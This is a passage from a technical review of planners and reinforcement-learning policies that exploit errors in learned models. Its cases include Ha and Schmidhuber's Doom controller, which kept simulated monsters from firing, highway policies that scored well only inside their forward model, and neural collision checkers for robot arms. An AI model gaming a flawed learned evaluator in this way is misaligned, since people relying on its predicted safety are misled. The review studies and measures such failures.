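Slowing a robot down should make its crashes gentler, so Kahn and colleagues also tested cruder forms of caution in the simulator. Replacing the standard deviation with a constant of 0.1, 1 or 10 made the drone no safer and worsened its flying. A constant of 100 made it much safer but left it far from its target speed. Raising the penalty for every collision did not reduce crashes. The benefit of using the standard deviation seems to have come from identifying which situations were uncertain.

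These results are consistent with exploitation, since a planner that ignores uncertainty will choose a fast action wherever the network wrongly predicts a clear path. They don't establish it, because Kahn and colleagues did not report how often the network was wrong about the sequences the planner rejected. The planner also chose from a short, fixed list of options, which limits how far it could search for errors, and the robots kept adding their crashes to the training data.

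*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, a 2018 follow-up, includes a one-dimensional example of how such a planner could fail. A network that had learned to predict collisions accurately for familiar obstacle positions was given an obstacle in an unfamiliar position. It predicted a collision for some of the actions that would hit the obstacle and a clear path for others, so a planner that relied on these predictions alone could have chosen one of the latter. The predictions were more uncertain on the obstacle's side, so a planner that took uncertainty into account would choose an action on the other side.

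### A novelty detector with a cautious fallback

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, checked whether the scene was familiar instead of checking the action. Their robot steered with a learned collision predictor in familiar surroundings and switched to a cautious rule in unfamiliar ones. It detected unfamiliar scenes with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder reconstructs images well if they resemble its training images and badly otherwise, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the scene is new. In familiar types of environment, the robot traveled 50% faster than with the cautious rule alone. In new types, it could use the cautious rule to collect more training data safely.

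A planner can't evade this kind of detector by searching over actions, because its choice of action doesn't change the image the detector has just checked. For the same reason, the detector can't catch a prediction that wrongly rates an unusual maneuver in a familiar corridor as safe. It can also miss unfamiliar scenes. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) calls the approach "naive" and reports that a redesigned autoencoder was much more powerful. Richter and Roy's 50% figure measures the speed the robot gained, not the crashes the detector prevented, so their work proposes a remedy for distribution shift but doesn't document a case of exploitation.

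### Monsters that never fired

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives a clear early description of exploitation in a video game. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room, in a scenario based on the shooter Doom. They first recorded 10,000 games played at random. One network compressed each frame to 64 numbers. A second, the world model, learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die in it. An evolutionary search then adjusted the 1,088 weights of a simple controller to make it survive as long as possible in the world model's predictions, without playing the real game.

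In early experiments, the search produced a controller whose movements kept the monsters from ever firing in some simulated games. When a fireball began to form, the controller's movements could make it vanish, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller received the world model's internal state, which is like letting a player read the game's memory. This made it easier for the search to find movements that manipulated the simulation.

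The death signal was learned, but it need not have been wrong. If there are no fireballs in the room, the correct prediction is that the agent survives. The false-safe error was in the predicted frames, which omitted the danger before the death signal came into play. (Some later video world models have a similar fault and leave out collisions.)

The world model predicted a range of possible next frames and drew one at random. A temperature setting controlled how random the draw was. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games. A game lasts at most 2,100 time steps, or about a minute, and an average above 750 steps counts as solving the task.

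| Temperature | Survival in the world model (steps) | Survival in the real game (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | not applicable | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers had almost perfect scores in the world model but did no better than random actions in the real game. At 0.10, this gap isn't strong evidence of exploitation, because the monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did. The model was nearly deterministic at that temperature and never switched to a future in which a fireball forms, so almost any controller would have scored well without exploiting an error. The case for exploitation rests on the early experiments, in which the controller's own movements kept the monsters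 from firing. Ha and Schmidhuber describe that behavior but don't report how often it occurred.

More randomness made such tricks harder to find. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller survived longer in the real game than in the world model, where the fireballs moved less predictably. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the work, explains that an agent able to survive in the noisier simulation can do well in the cleaner original. At 1.30, the simulation was so hard that the controller's average score in the real game fell, though its results also varied less. Choosing the best temperature required testing the controllers in the real game, which is easy for a game but would be dangerous for a car.

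### Policies trained on highway recordings

Henaff and colleagues trained policies inside a learned model of real traffic, and their results are the clearest early case of exploitation in driving. They extracted 5,596 car trajectories from 45 minutes of video of Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area, recorded by cameras on a 30-story building. For each car at each moment, they drew a small overhead picture with the lane markings, the neighboring cars and the car itself in separate color channels. A network called the forward model learned to predict the next picture, along with the car's position and velocity, from the previous 20 states and the car's acceleration and steering.

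The policy was a second network, which chose the acceleration and steering. Its training took place entirely inside the forward model:

1. The program picked a starting moment from the recordings.
2. The policy chose an action, the forward model predicted the result, and the policy chose its next action from that prediction. This repeated for a set number of steps.
3. The program added up the costs of the predicted states. Each state's cost was a proximity cost plus 0.2 times a lane cost. The proximity cost rose as other cars came close, and the lane cost rose as the car overlapped the lane markings.
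4. The program calculated how each of the policy's weights affected the total and changed the weights to reduce it. The forward model's weights stayed fixed.

Henaff and colleagues also trained policies with an uncertainty penalty. They ran the forward model several times on the same input, switching off different random units each time, and added up the variances of its outputs. They added a penalty to the policy's cost only when this sum exceeded its average on the training data for predictions the same number of steps ahead.

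In each test, the policy drove one car through recorded traffic it had not trained on, while the other cars repeated their recorded movements. A run succeeded if the car reached the end of the road segment without hitting another car or leaving the road.

| Driver | Predicted cost | Uncertainty | Average distance | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy without penalty | 0.05 | 1,081.2 | 14.9 m | 0% |
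| Policy with penalty | 0.13 | 0.4 | 168.8 m | 73.5% |
| Constant speed and direction | not reported | not reported | 87.3 m | 16.2% |
| Human drivers in the recordings | not reported | not reported | 209.4 m | 100% |

The policy trained without the penalty had less than half the predicted cost of the policy trained with it, but it never succeeded. It also did far worse than a car that kept its speed and direction. Ordinary model error would not explain such a low predicted cost. Henaff and colleagues conclude that the policy exploited errors in the forward model. They don't report how real outcomes changed as the predicted cost fell during training, so the evidence that the two diverged comes from comparing the finished policies. This comparison is fair when the forward model is deterministic, because the two training methods then differ only in the penalty.

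The other cars did not react to the test car, so some of the crashes might not have happened on a real road. This made the test harder for both policies and can't explain the gap between them.

Randomness in the model did not solve the problem here, although it had in the Doom experiments. Henaff and colleagues also trained a policy without the penalty in a forward model that sampled different possible futures. That policy also had a success rate of 0% and covered 17.1 meters on average. Unlike Ha and Schmidhuber, they did not vary the amount of randomness, so a noisier model might have helped.

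Training a policy to match the human trajectories was another way to keep it near familiar states. With the deterministic forward model and no uncertainty penalty, this method reached a success rate of 63.7%, compared with 7.3% for an imitation policy trained only one step at a time. Both this method and the one with the penalty improved greatly when training simulated more steps into the future, because training could then correct actions that would lead the car into unfamiliar situations only later.

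### Where the highway model went wrong

The appendices describe a fixed formula for the costs. The proximity cost is computed by multiplying a zone around the car by the channel of the predicted image that contains the other cars, then taking the highest value. The lane cost uses a smaller zone and the channel with the lane markings. But the appendices also describe a network trained to predict both costs from the forward model's output, and Henaff and colleagues don't make clear which of the two methods they used to train the policies.

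If they used the formula, the false-safe errors must have come from the forward model. It would have predicted pictures in which nearby cars were missing or too far away, and the formula would have returned the correct cost for the wrong picture. If they used the cost network, it could also have misjudged pictures unlike its training data. The forward model is implicated either way, because the uncertainty of 1,081 measures disagreement in its own predictions. The penalty's success doesn't rule out errors in the cost network, since keeping the predicted pictures familiar would have made that network more reliable too.

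A different failure came from the objective. The proximity zone got shorter at lower speeds, so a policy could reduce its cost by slowing down. Some policies slowed excessively and tried to speed up only when another car came close. Henaff and colleagues prevented this by changing how the program calculated the gradients. Slowing down would have reduced the cost even with a perfect forward model, so these policies were not exploiting the learned model.

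The forward model that sampled different futures could also underestimate the effects of the car's own actions. It had an extra input, called a latent variable, for anything the action did not determine, such as another driver's decision to brake. During training, a helper network computed this variable from the true next state, which also reflected the car's action. The forward model could therefore infer the action's effects from the latent variable and rely less on the action itself.

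Henaff and colleagues tested the consequences by training policies with latent variables computed from the recordings instead of random ones, and the success rate fell from 63.6% to 19.2%. They then retrained the forward model, sometimes giving it a random latent variable so that it had to rely on the action. This raised the success rate to 72.1% with random latent variables and 30.8% with computed ones. All four policies were trained with the uncertainty penalty, so it evidently gave little protection against this error.

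### Searching for the path an expert would take

A planner can also use a learned model of good driving instead of an explicit collision cost. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained networks to estimate how likely an expert would be to drive a particular path in a given scene. The planner used gradients to adjust a path until it had a high estimated likelihood and ended near the goal. A false-safe error occurs in this planner when the networks rate a dangerous path as typical of an expert.

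Filos and colleagues trained an ensemble, meaning several networks for the same task, to learn from an automatic driver in one town in CARLA, a driving simulator. They then compared planners that combined the networks' scores in different ways. The test tasks included roundabouts, hills and turns at unusual angles, none of which had appeared in training. The table shows how often each planner reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

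| Score the planner maximized | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score from one network | 74.3% | 47.1% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Highest score in the ensemble | 68.6% | 50.9% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| Average score | 84.3% | 64.5% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Lowest score in the ensemble | 87.1% | 62.7% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

A planner that uses the highest score from any network can pick a dangerous path if just one network overrates it, while a planner that uses the lowest score does so only if all of them overrate it. On roundabouts, the highest-score planner succeeded in 3 of 50 runs and the lowest-score planner in 21, as one would expect if planners exploit the networks' errors. The highest-score planner did worse than a planner with one network on roundabouts and unusual turns, but slightly better in the busy town and on hills. The lowest-score planner did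 better than the one-network planner on all four tasks, though this may be partly because combining networks can also reduce ordinary errors.

Two further results suggest that much of the failure was ordinary error under distribution shift. An imitation network that chose its controls directly, without search, had the same 20% success rate on roundabouts as the planner with one network. When Filos and colleagues restricted the planner to 64 paths typical of the training data, it did noticeably worse in unfamiliar scenes than with gradient search. If the search had mainly been finding errors, limiting the paths should have helped. The restriction is an imperfect test, however, because paths from ordinary junctions may not fit a roundabout.

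On roundabouts, Filos and colleagues found about 36% fewer infractions per kilometer when the planner used the lowest score than when it used the highest, but the results varied widely. Infractions included both accidents and traffic violations, and they did not report collisions separately.

They also collected 50 scenes that led to a crash for each of two methods and checked for warning signs four seconds before the crash. Disagreement within the ensemble was a useful warning, but a single network's estimated likelihood was not. Networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer.

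### Assuming that the other driver will yield

The safety of a left turn across traffic depends on what the oncoming driver does. In *Contingencies from Observations*, Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict how two cars would move together and compared several ways of planning with it. One planner searched for the best combination of paths for both cars, even though it could control only its own.

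The joint planner maximized the sum of two main terms, the log-likelihood of both paths and a score for ending near the goal. A simplified calculation shows why it tended to choose plans in which others yielded. If the other driver yields half the time, such a plan lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.7, and if they yield one time in ten, by 2.3. The goal score falls by half the squared distance from the goal, so stopping 3 meters short lowers that score by 4.5. A plan that relies on the other driver yielding, even when that is unlikely, therefore has a higher total than one that stops and waits.

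Rhinehart and colleagues tested the planners in CARLA on left turns, overtaking and right turns, with 30 runs of each. The first number in each cell is how many runs reached the goal, and the second is how many did so as quickly as an expert would and without a near-collision.

| Planner | Left turns | Overtaking | Right turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses the best joint future | 30 / 9 | 29 / 12 | 23 / 9 |
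| Chooses one fixed path that allows for both responses | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 |
| Plans a response to each thing the other driver might do | 29 / 28 | 27 / 27 | 27 / 27 |

The joint planner reached the goal in 82 of 90 runs but was both quick and safe in only 30. It had a near-collision every time the other car did not yield. Rhinehart and colleagues don't report how often it collided. The second planner always waited, which was safe but slow. The third could enter the intersection, watch the other car, and then turn or wait. It was quick and safe in 82 runs.

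The joint planner fails because it treats another driver's decision as part of the car's own plan. The model could be right that the other driver might yield, and the planner would still choose the future in which that happens. A perfect model would not correct this, so these failures are not cases of a planner exploiting a learned model's errors. The third planner drove well with the same learned model, which confirms that the model contained enough information to do so.

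A more recent planner can fail in a similar way because its predictions become wrong during the search. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) predicts how nearby cars would react to each of five rough plans, then refines each plan with the cross-entropy method while keeping the predicted reactions fixed. If the refined plan moves far from the rough one, the planner can rely on other drivers to make room for a maneuver its car will no longer perform.

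INTERACT limits this with a penalty for moving away from the rough plan. When Distelzweig and colleagues removed the penalty, the car's progress score rose by 4.0 points on a set of difficult simulated scenarios, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points. On a set of lane changes, the safety score fell by 6.7 points. This is evidence that search caused harm, since the planner drove less safely when it had more freedom to optimize against the same kind of prediction. Some of the loss may reflect the planner's objective, which rewards progress as well as safety. Making the penalty five times stronger than normal did not improve safety further and reduced progress on the difficult scenarios by 2.5 points.

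## Neural collision checkers for robot arms and neural maps, 2019 to 2026

A robot arm reaching into a shelf mostly faces objects that stay still, whereas a driving model has to predict what other people will do. Whether an arm's pose collides is then a question of geometry, and a simulator can label millions of poses in under an hour. Where the shapes are known, an engineer can also run an exact check on any path the planner chooses. The selected error rate, the share of chosen plans that the checker wrongly passed, should therefore be easiest to measure for arms. The main studies don't report it, though several come close.

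### Learning clearance from joint angles

In *Neural Collision Clearance Estimator for Batched Motion Planning*, Kew, Ichter and colleagues (2019) trained a network called ClearanceNet to predict clearance, the shortest distance between a robot and anything it could hit, including itself. A positive clearance means the pose is free of collisions, and a negative one gives the depth of the overlap. The network's input is a list of joint angles and the positions of any movable objects. Its training data came from a program that placed the robot and the objects at random a million times and measured each clearance with an exact geometric method. The shapes of the robot and the obstacles are not part of the input, and the network learns them only indirectly from the distances, so a new obstacle requires retraining.

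A planner can discard every pose whose predicted clearance is below a threshold. It can also use the gradient, which gives the predicted change in clearance as each joint turns. If the network predicts a clearance of 1 cm and a gradient of 20 cm per radian for the elbow, turning the elbow by 0.1 radians should raise the clearance to 3 cm. If the network overestimates the clearance, the planner can accept a colliding pose, and an error in the gradient can lead it to move the arm toward an obstacle.

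ClearanceNet classified 91% to 96% of random poses correctly, depending on the scene, and in large batches it was up to 845 times as fast as the exact method. But a path consists of many poses, so even a low error rate can make a collision likely. If 1 in 100 of the poses the network labels collision-free is actually in collision, and the errors are independent, a path of 100 such poses has a 63% chance of containing at least one collision. A high crash rate in an arm that uses a learned checker is therefore weak evidence of exploitation, because ordinary error can also cause it.

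### How often did the exact check find a collision?

Kew and colleagues built a planner, CN-RRT, that treats ClearanceNet's output as a suggestion. Like an ordinary RRT, it grows a search tree from the starting pose, but it sends up to 5,000 poses at a time to the network. It starts with a strict clearance threshold and relaxes it if it has not found a path by a set deadline. The checker is therefore most permissive on the hardest problems, where free space is tight and a gap wrongly marked as safe is most useful to the search.

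Once the tree reaches the goal, the planner runs an exact check on every pose of the path. If a pose collides, the planner moves it along the network's gradient, away from the obstacle, until it passes the exact check. If that fails, an ordinary RRT with exact checks replans that section of the path. The robot only executes paths that have passed exact checks, so ClearanceNet's errors can make planning slower but not less safe.

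The exact check could have measured the selected error rate directly, since it examined every path the learned checker had passed. Kew and colleagues don't report how many paths needed repair. They do report the average number of exact checks per problem, over 500 problems in each scene:

| Scene | CN-RRT | CN-RRT without gradient repair | RRT with exact checks only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two arms and a block | 7,400 | 14,800 | 24,500 |
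| Two arms and a model of R2-D2 | 500 | 5,400 | 14,500 |
| One arm and three movable objects | 18,800 | 26,700 | 25,700 |

Removing the gradient step multiplied the exact checks by more than ten in the R2-D2 scene. This would not have happened if no path had needed repair, so the network must have accepted some colliding poses there. In the scene with three movable objects, CN-RRT ran 73% as many exact checks as a planner without a network, far more than it takes to confirm a finished path.

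These counts can't be converted into a share of plans. When the search with the network runs out of time, CN-RRT uses the exact planner for the whole problem, and the average includes those checks too. The counts also vary widely between problems (the standard deviation in the last scene was 52,200), which suggests that a few hard problems account for most of them. Even if the share were known, interpreting it would require a baseline, such as the share of network-approved random paths that collide.

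### A checker for partly hidden scenes

Exact repair is impossible when the robot sees the scene only through a depth camera. Danielczuk and colleagues trained a network called SceneCollisionNet for this case. It divides the measured points into blocks about 10 cm wide and computes a list of features for each block. For each object it checks, including the robot's own links, it combines the block features with the object's features and the object's position relative to the nearest block, then returns a probability of collision.

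The network's 93% accuracy was measured on objects moving along random straight lines. On a second benchmark of 192,000 grasps in cluttered scenes, its accuracy was 92.4%, but only 21% of the grasps it labeled collision-free really were. Accuracy could be this high because nearly all the grasps collided. The published figures imply that only about 5% were collision-free, so a checker that rejected every grasp would have been about 95% accurate. A robot that picked at random among the grasps the network passed would have collided about four times in five, even without any optimization. With the gripper 5 cm further back, 73% of the poses the network passed were collision-free. The robot's planner aimed for one of these set-back poses, and a preset motion covered the remaining distance to the object.

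The planner, a version of MPPI, sampled 300 trajectories of 40 steps once a second around a straight line to the goal. It cut each one off at the first predicted collision and executed the one that ended closest to the goal. This ranking favors missed collisions. If the network misses a box on one of the 300 trajectories, that trajectory continues to the goal and the planner executes it. The same effect appears in the worked example with the 87% collision rate, though the misses here are probably less independent.

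Danielczuk and colleagues tested the system on a real arm. In the rearrangement scenes, where objects were placed randomly on a table, 25 of 27 grasps and 20 of 27 placements succeeded. They attributed five of the seven failed placements to collision errors in the trajectory or the placement position. In four other scenes, the arm had to carry objects over a tall barrier, and 12 of 17 placements succeeded. Three of the five failures came from collisions along the way or a badly chosen placement position. Across both sets of scenes, these errors caused about 18% of attempted placements to fail.

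That is well above the network's 7% error rate, but the 7% applies to a single query, and each placement depended on thousands of queries. These trials don't show whether the planner favored trajectories that the network misjudged, because Danielczuk and colleagues don't report the scores of the rejected trajectories or how often the network wrongly classified them as collision-free. They could have tested the placement rule by having the arm use a random spot that the network accepted instead of the lowest one, and comparing the collisions.

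### Shelves and hidden walls

*CabiNet* (Murali, Mousavian and colleagues, 2023) trained a similar network on 60 billion queries from over 650,000 simulated scenes, including shelves, drawers and cabinets. On a benchmark of five kinds of scene, in which half of the queries were collisions, CabiNet was right 89.0% of the time. SceneCollisionNet, trained only on tabletop scenes, was right 69.9% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so distribution shift had removed more than half of SceneCollisionNet's advantage over chance.

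The planner also had worse candidates to choose from when working in shelves. Murali and colleagues point out that when an arm moves from one compartment to another, most trajectories sampled around the straight line pass through the divider. Nearly every candidate that would reach the goal therefore collides, and the planner depends on the checker to catch them all. They kept the same checker and changed the candidates by adding a second network, which proposed waypoints in open space that led the arm out of the compartment before it headed for its goal.

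In simulation, the waypoints raised the success rate of this middle stage from 21% to 80%. Without them, the planner may have been choosing trajectories through dividers that the checker missed, or the checker may have caught every divider and left the arm stuck in its compartment. Either would explain the increase, and the published results don't show which happened. The overall success rate was still only 37%, but it was 15% when the same planner and waypoints were used with an ordinary map of occupied space.

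On a real arm, 16 of 24 attempts succeeded. Of the eight failures, five happened while the arm was carrying an object between compartments, two during picking and one during placing. Murali and colleagues attribute three failures to parts of the shelf that the camera couldn't see. These failures would be exploitation rather than ordinary errors if the arm had a safe route that the planner rated worse, but the published results don't show whether it did.

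### Descent through a space of poses

Arm planners that use gradient descent can also leave their training data. Hung, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Reaching Through Latent Space*, trained a network to compress an arm's joint angles and hand position into a code of seven numbers and to decode them again. It learned only from valid poses, so most codes near those in its training data decode to valid poses too. The planner starts from the code of the current pose and repeatedly changes it to reduce three costs:

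- the distance between the decoded hand position and the target
- the probability of collision that a second network predicts for that code
- a prior loss, which rises as the code becomes less typical of the training data

Each step decodes to a new set of joint angles, and the sequence of these is the path.

The planner includes the prior loss because the decoder produces the joint angles and the hand position as separate outputs. These agree on familiar codes, but on unfamiliar ones the decoder may put the hand at the target while the joint angles put it somewhere else. Descent on the target distance alone does not avoid such codes, since the cost depends only on the decoded hand position. Hung and colleagues illustrate a run without the prior loss in which the code starts among the training data, drifts to the edge, and decodes to a meaningless pose. With the prior loss, the planner brought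 the hand within 5 mm of the target in over 90% of 1,000 tests without obstacles.

Yamada, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Scene Embeddings for Gradient-Based Motion Planning in Latent Space*, replaced the collision predictor, which had handled only cylinders, with one adapted from SceneCollisionNet. They also made the planner reject any decoded pose with a predicted collision probability of 0.4 or more and continue the descent. If the probability is lower, the planner checks the poses between the last accepted pose and the new one. If, for example, the third of ten such poses collides, the planner returns to the last accepted pose and cuts the weight on reaching the target to three tenths, so the next attempt gives more priority to avoiding the obstacle.

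They tested versions of the planner on 100 simulated scenes:

| Version | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Full planner | 88% |
| Without the rejection rule | 75% |
| Without the collision cost | 46% |
| Without the prior loss | 35% |

Removing the prior loss did more harm than removing the collision cost. Yamada and colleagues explain that, without the prior loss, gradient descent moves the latent code into unfamiliar regions, where the decoded joint angles and hand position no longer match. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that a planner exploited a learned model, and it resembles the highway policies that failed without an uncertainty penalty. But the error they describe is in the model of the arm, and a missed target is not a false-safe error. Their table counts both collisions and missed targets as failures, so it doesn't show how many of the extra failures were collisions.

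The rejection rule uses a threshold to stop the optimizer from accepting predicted collision risk in exchange for progress toward the target, as it could if it only added up costs. The rule doesn't catch collisions that the predictor misses, because the threshold is applied to the same predictor's output. It may even add some selection for those misses, since the planner keeps changing a rejected pose until the predicted collision probability falls below 0.4.

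### Maps learned from photographs

Some robots plan in a neural radiance field, or NeRF, a network trained to reproduce photographs of a scene. It assigns each point in space a color and a density, which describes how strongly the point blocks light. A planner can check for collisions by treating every point above some density as solid, but the cutoff is arbitrary. *CATNIPS* (2023) shows that a map made this way can look reasonable at one cutoff and quickly lose its obstacles at higher ones.

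The method in *CATNIPS* converts density into a probability. It treats the scene as a random cloud of tiny particles, with more of them where the density is high. Adding up the density over the robot's volume gives the expected number of particles inside the robot, *Λ*. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of at most *N* particles is

*P = e^(−Λ) × (1 + Λ + Λ²/2! + … + Λ^N/N!)*

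The user chooses the required certainty and how much overlap to tolerate, which sets *N*. Suppose the user requires 95% certainty that the robot overlaps with at most 2 particles. A position where *Λ* is 0.8 passes because *P* is 95.3%, but one where *Λ* is 1 fails because *P* is 92.0%. The planner marks every position as safe or unsafe, finds the shortest route through the safe ones, and fits a smooth curve inside a tube around that route.

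The 95% applies to each point of the curve separately, so it doesn't limit the risk of the whole flight to 5%. It is also calculated from the NeRF, which may not match the room. If the photographs missed one side of a pillar and the network gives it a low density, the expected number of particles there is low and the position passes the collision check. A search for the shortest route would use such a hole for the same reason that an off-road planner crosses a ditch where the map rates one cell as easy to cross. This follows from the method's design, but *CATNIPS* doesn't report such a failure.

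### Distances to a whole motion

A planner that checks for collisions only at separate moments can also miss one that happens between them, even with exact geometry. ARMTD, the planner from *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (2020), avoids this by computing a reachable set, a region that provably contains all the space the arm will sweep through during a motion. Every motion ends with a stop, so if the planner can't find a safe new motion in time, the arm completes the old one and halts.

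In *Reachability-based Trajectory Design with Neural Implicit Safety Constraints*, Michaux, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a network, RDF, to predict the distance between an obstacle and the region the arm sweeps through during a motion. The planner chooses one acceleration for each of the seven joints and accepts only motions whose predicted distance exceeds a 3 cm buffer. On 1,000 random motions, the network's error averaged 0.55 cm, but the largest error was 11 cm, nearly four times the buffer.

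They compared RDF with ARMTD, with a learned distance for separate poses, and with CHOMP, an established optimizer that has no learned model and treats collisions as a cost. Each planner had 500 simulated trials with 5 obstacles and 500 with 10. With 0.3 seconds for each planning step, the results were:

| Planner | Reached goal, 5 obstacles | Collided | Reached goal, 10 obstacles | Collided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
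| RDF (learned, whole motion) | 398 | 0 | 319 | 0 |
| Learned distance, separate poses | 420 | 0 | 352 | 0 |
| ARMTD (proven bounds) | 479 | 0 | 301 | 0 |
| CHOMP | 392 | 108 | 301 | 199 |

The learned planners also had no collisions at the other time limits. At 0.033 seconds, ARMTD never reached the goal, while RDF still reached it in 384 trials with 5 obstacles.

This is evidence that a planner can use a learned distance without finding its worst errors. Zero collisions in 500 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, but a planner drawn strongly to 11 cm errors should have hit something. Several features of the design probably helped. The planner could adjust only seven numbers, all within the range of the training data, and the obstacles were cubes of one fixed size. The training distances came from regions deliberately larger than the arm's true path, so many of the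 network's overestimates would still have left some clearance. The arm also stopped when it had no good plan, so it never had to follow a doubtful one.

Kwon, Michaux and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres*, found similar results with a network that predicts the swept region as a set of spheres. Their planner, CROWS, enlarges each sphere by a margin of up to 0.75 cm, which covered 99.9% of the errors on random test motions. In 100 scenes with 20 obstacles each, CROWS reached the goal without a collision 58 times, compared with 62 for SPARROWS, the planner with proven bounds that CROWS imitates. TrajOpt, which checks for collisions at separate moments, reached the goal 9 times and collided 91 times. CROWS took 0.16 seconds per planning step and SPARROWS took 0.18, so learning saved little time.

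The crash rates of the planners without learned models depend on how each one handles failure. In Michaux and colleagues' tests, CHOMP collided in every trial it failed, but Kwon and colleagues, who gave it up to 100 seconds to plan, list no collisions for it. Comparing either learned planner with CHOMP or TrajOpt is therefore a weak test of learned models. The proven planners are a fairer comparison, and the learned planners matched them on collisions.

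### Random motions and chosen ones

The accuracy figures for all these checkers come from motions that a program generated without regard to the checker's predictions. Even the conformal margin in CROWS is guaranteed only for motions drawn in the same way as its test set. An exact check of the motions the planner chose would show whether the checkers are as accurate on those, and it takes almost no computation in a simulator.

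A bound on the error at every pose would make the comparison unnecessary, because it would hold for chosen motions as well as random ones. Michaux and colleagues name such a bound as future work. Kew and colleagues note that clearance is Lipschitz continuous, which means it can't change faster than a fixed rate as the joints turn. This property could provide a bound. Suppose neither the true clearance nor the network's prediction can change by more than 1 meter per radian, and the error at a tested pose is 0.5 cm. At a pose 0.01 radians away, each of the two quantities can have changed by at most 1 cm, so the error is at most 2.5 cm and a 3 cm buffer would cover it.

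Testing the poses of a seven-joint arm densely is difficult because it takes so many tests. To put every pose within 0.01 radians of a tested one at each joint, an engineer would have to test every combination of joint angles at intervals of 0.02 radians. If every joint can turn a full circle, that comes to about 3 × 10^17 poses, 300 billion times as many as ClearanceNet had in its training set.

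## Learned cost models in Safety Gym and its successors, 2019 to 2026

The studies of robot arms rarely compare predicted collisions with real ones for the motions a planner chose. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to maximize reward, has benchmarks that make this comparison easy. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which the simulator returns a cost, separate from the reward, whenever the robot touches something it should avoid. Ji and colleagues released a larger successor, Safety-Gymnasium, in 2023.

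The simulator computes cost exactly, so errors arise only when an agent optimizes against a learned estimate of it. Some agents plan or practice inside a learned model of the environment. Many also train a cost critic, a network that estimates the total future cost of an action, and adjust their policy to keep that estimate low.

### Robots, hazards and a cost limit

The simplest robot, Point, can turn and move forward or backward on a flat floor. Car steers by driving its two wheels at different speeds, and Racecar handles like a real car. In the main tasks, as described in *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), the robot has to reach a series of goals, push a box to them, or press whichever button is lit. It must avoid pillars and danger zones, as well as fragile vases in the goal tasks and moving objects called gremlins in the button tasks. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps.

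Formally, each task is a constrained Markov decision process. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy

*E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d*

where *c* is the cost at each step, *d* is the limit, and the discount factor *γ*, often 0.99, gives later steps less weight. Published scores usually leave out the discount, and the usual limit is 25. If each step of contact costs 1, a robot that spends 25 of its 1,000 steps touching hazards counts as safe. Contact with a hazard is therefore no sign that a learned model was wrong.

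Most agents turn the limit into a penalty by maximizing reward − *λ* × (cost − *d*), where the Lagrange multiplier *λ* rises while the cost is above the limit *d* and falls while it is below.

### Inflating the cost where the model is uncertain

Learning a model of the environment reduces the amount of real experience an agent needs. In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot called HalfCheetah to run within a speed limit. Their method, CAP, needed 100,000 steps, while a model-free Lagrangian method needed a million to earn a similar reward and broke the limit in 108 episodes during training.

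A plan that keeps to the limit in the model can still break it in reality. Ma and colleagues prove that the excess is at most a constant times the model's error, added up over the states and actions the model predicts. CAP therefore plans with an inflated cost:

*c(s, a) + κ × u(s, a)*

Here *u* measures the model's uncertainty about the result of action *a* in state *s*, and *κ* sets the degree of caution. For HalfCheetah, *u* is the largest spread that any of five networks predicts. After each episode, CAP raises *κ* if the real cost exceeded the limit and lowers it otherwise. The planner, a version of the cross-entropy method, keeps the highest-reward action sequences within the limit, or the lowest-cost sequences if too few are within it.

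Ma and colleagues tested CAP on HalfCheetah, where the cost is the running speed, and on Car-Racing, a driving game in which each step with a skidding wheel adds 1 to the cost. They also tried fixed values of *κ*. The rewards and costs below are averages over the last ten episodes. The other columns count episodes over the limit during all of training, which lasted about 100 episodes for HalfCheetah and 200 for Car-Racing.

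| *κ* | HalfCheetah reward | Cost (limit 152) | Episodes over limit | Car-Racing reward | Cost (limit 0) | Episodes over limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive | 1,456.3 | 144.3 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |
| 10 | −36.5 | 5.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 1,092.9 | 111.5 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,774.4 | 179.9 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149.0 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 1,588.0 | 198.1 | 80.0 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184.0 |

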